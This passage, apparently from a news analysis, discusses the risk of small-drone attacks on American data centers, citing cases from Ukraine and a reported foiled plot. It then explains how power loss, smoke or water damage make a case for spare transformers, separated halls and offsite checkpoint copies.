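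Jaz Banga, chief executive of the drone security company Airspace Defense, disagrees. He told a conference in March that the problem was already "real here, locally". Banga has a commercial interest in saying so, but distance is a weaker defense against small drones than against missiles. In June 2025, Ukraine damaged bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had launched from trucks nearby. US officials said they had foiled a planned drone attack on a sporting event at the White House in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Drones And National Security* (2026). Small drones carry much less explosive than the drones that hit Amazon, so exposed transformers and chillers are more plausible targets than the data halls.

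The strikes are evidence of how an American data center would fail once hit, because a loss of power, smoke in the cooling system or water on the racks does much the same harm in Texas as in Bahrain. They can't be used to estimate how often someone will attack an American site. But a tornado or an ordinary fire can cause all three kinds of damage, so an operator that expects no drones still has reason to buy spare transformers, separate its halls and keep tested copies of its checkpoints somewhere else.
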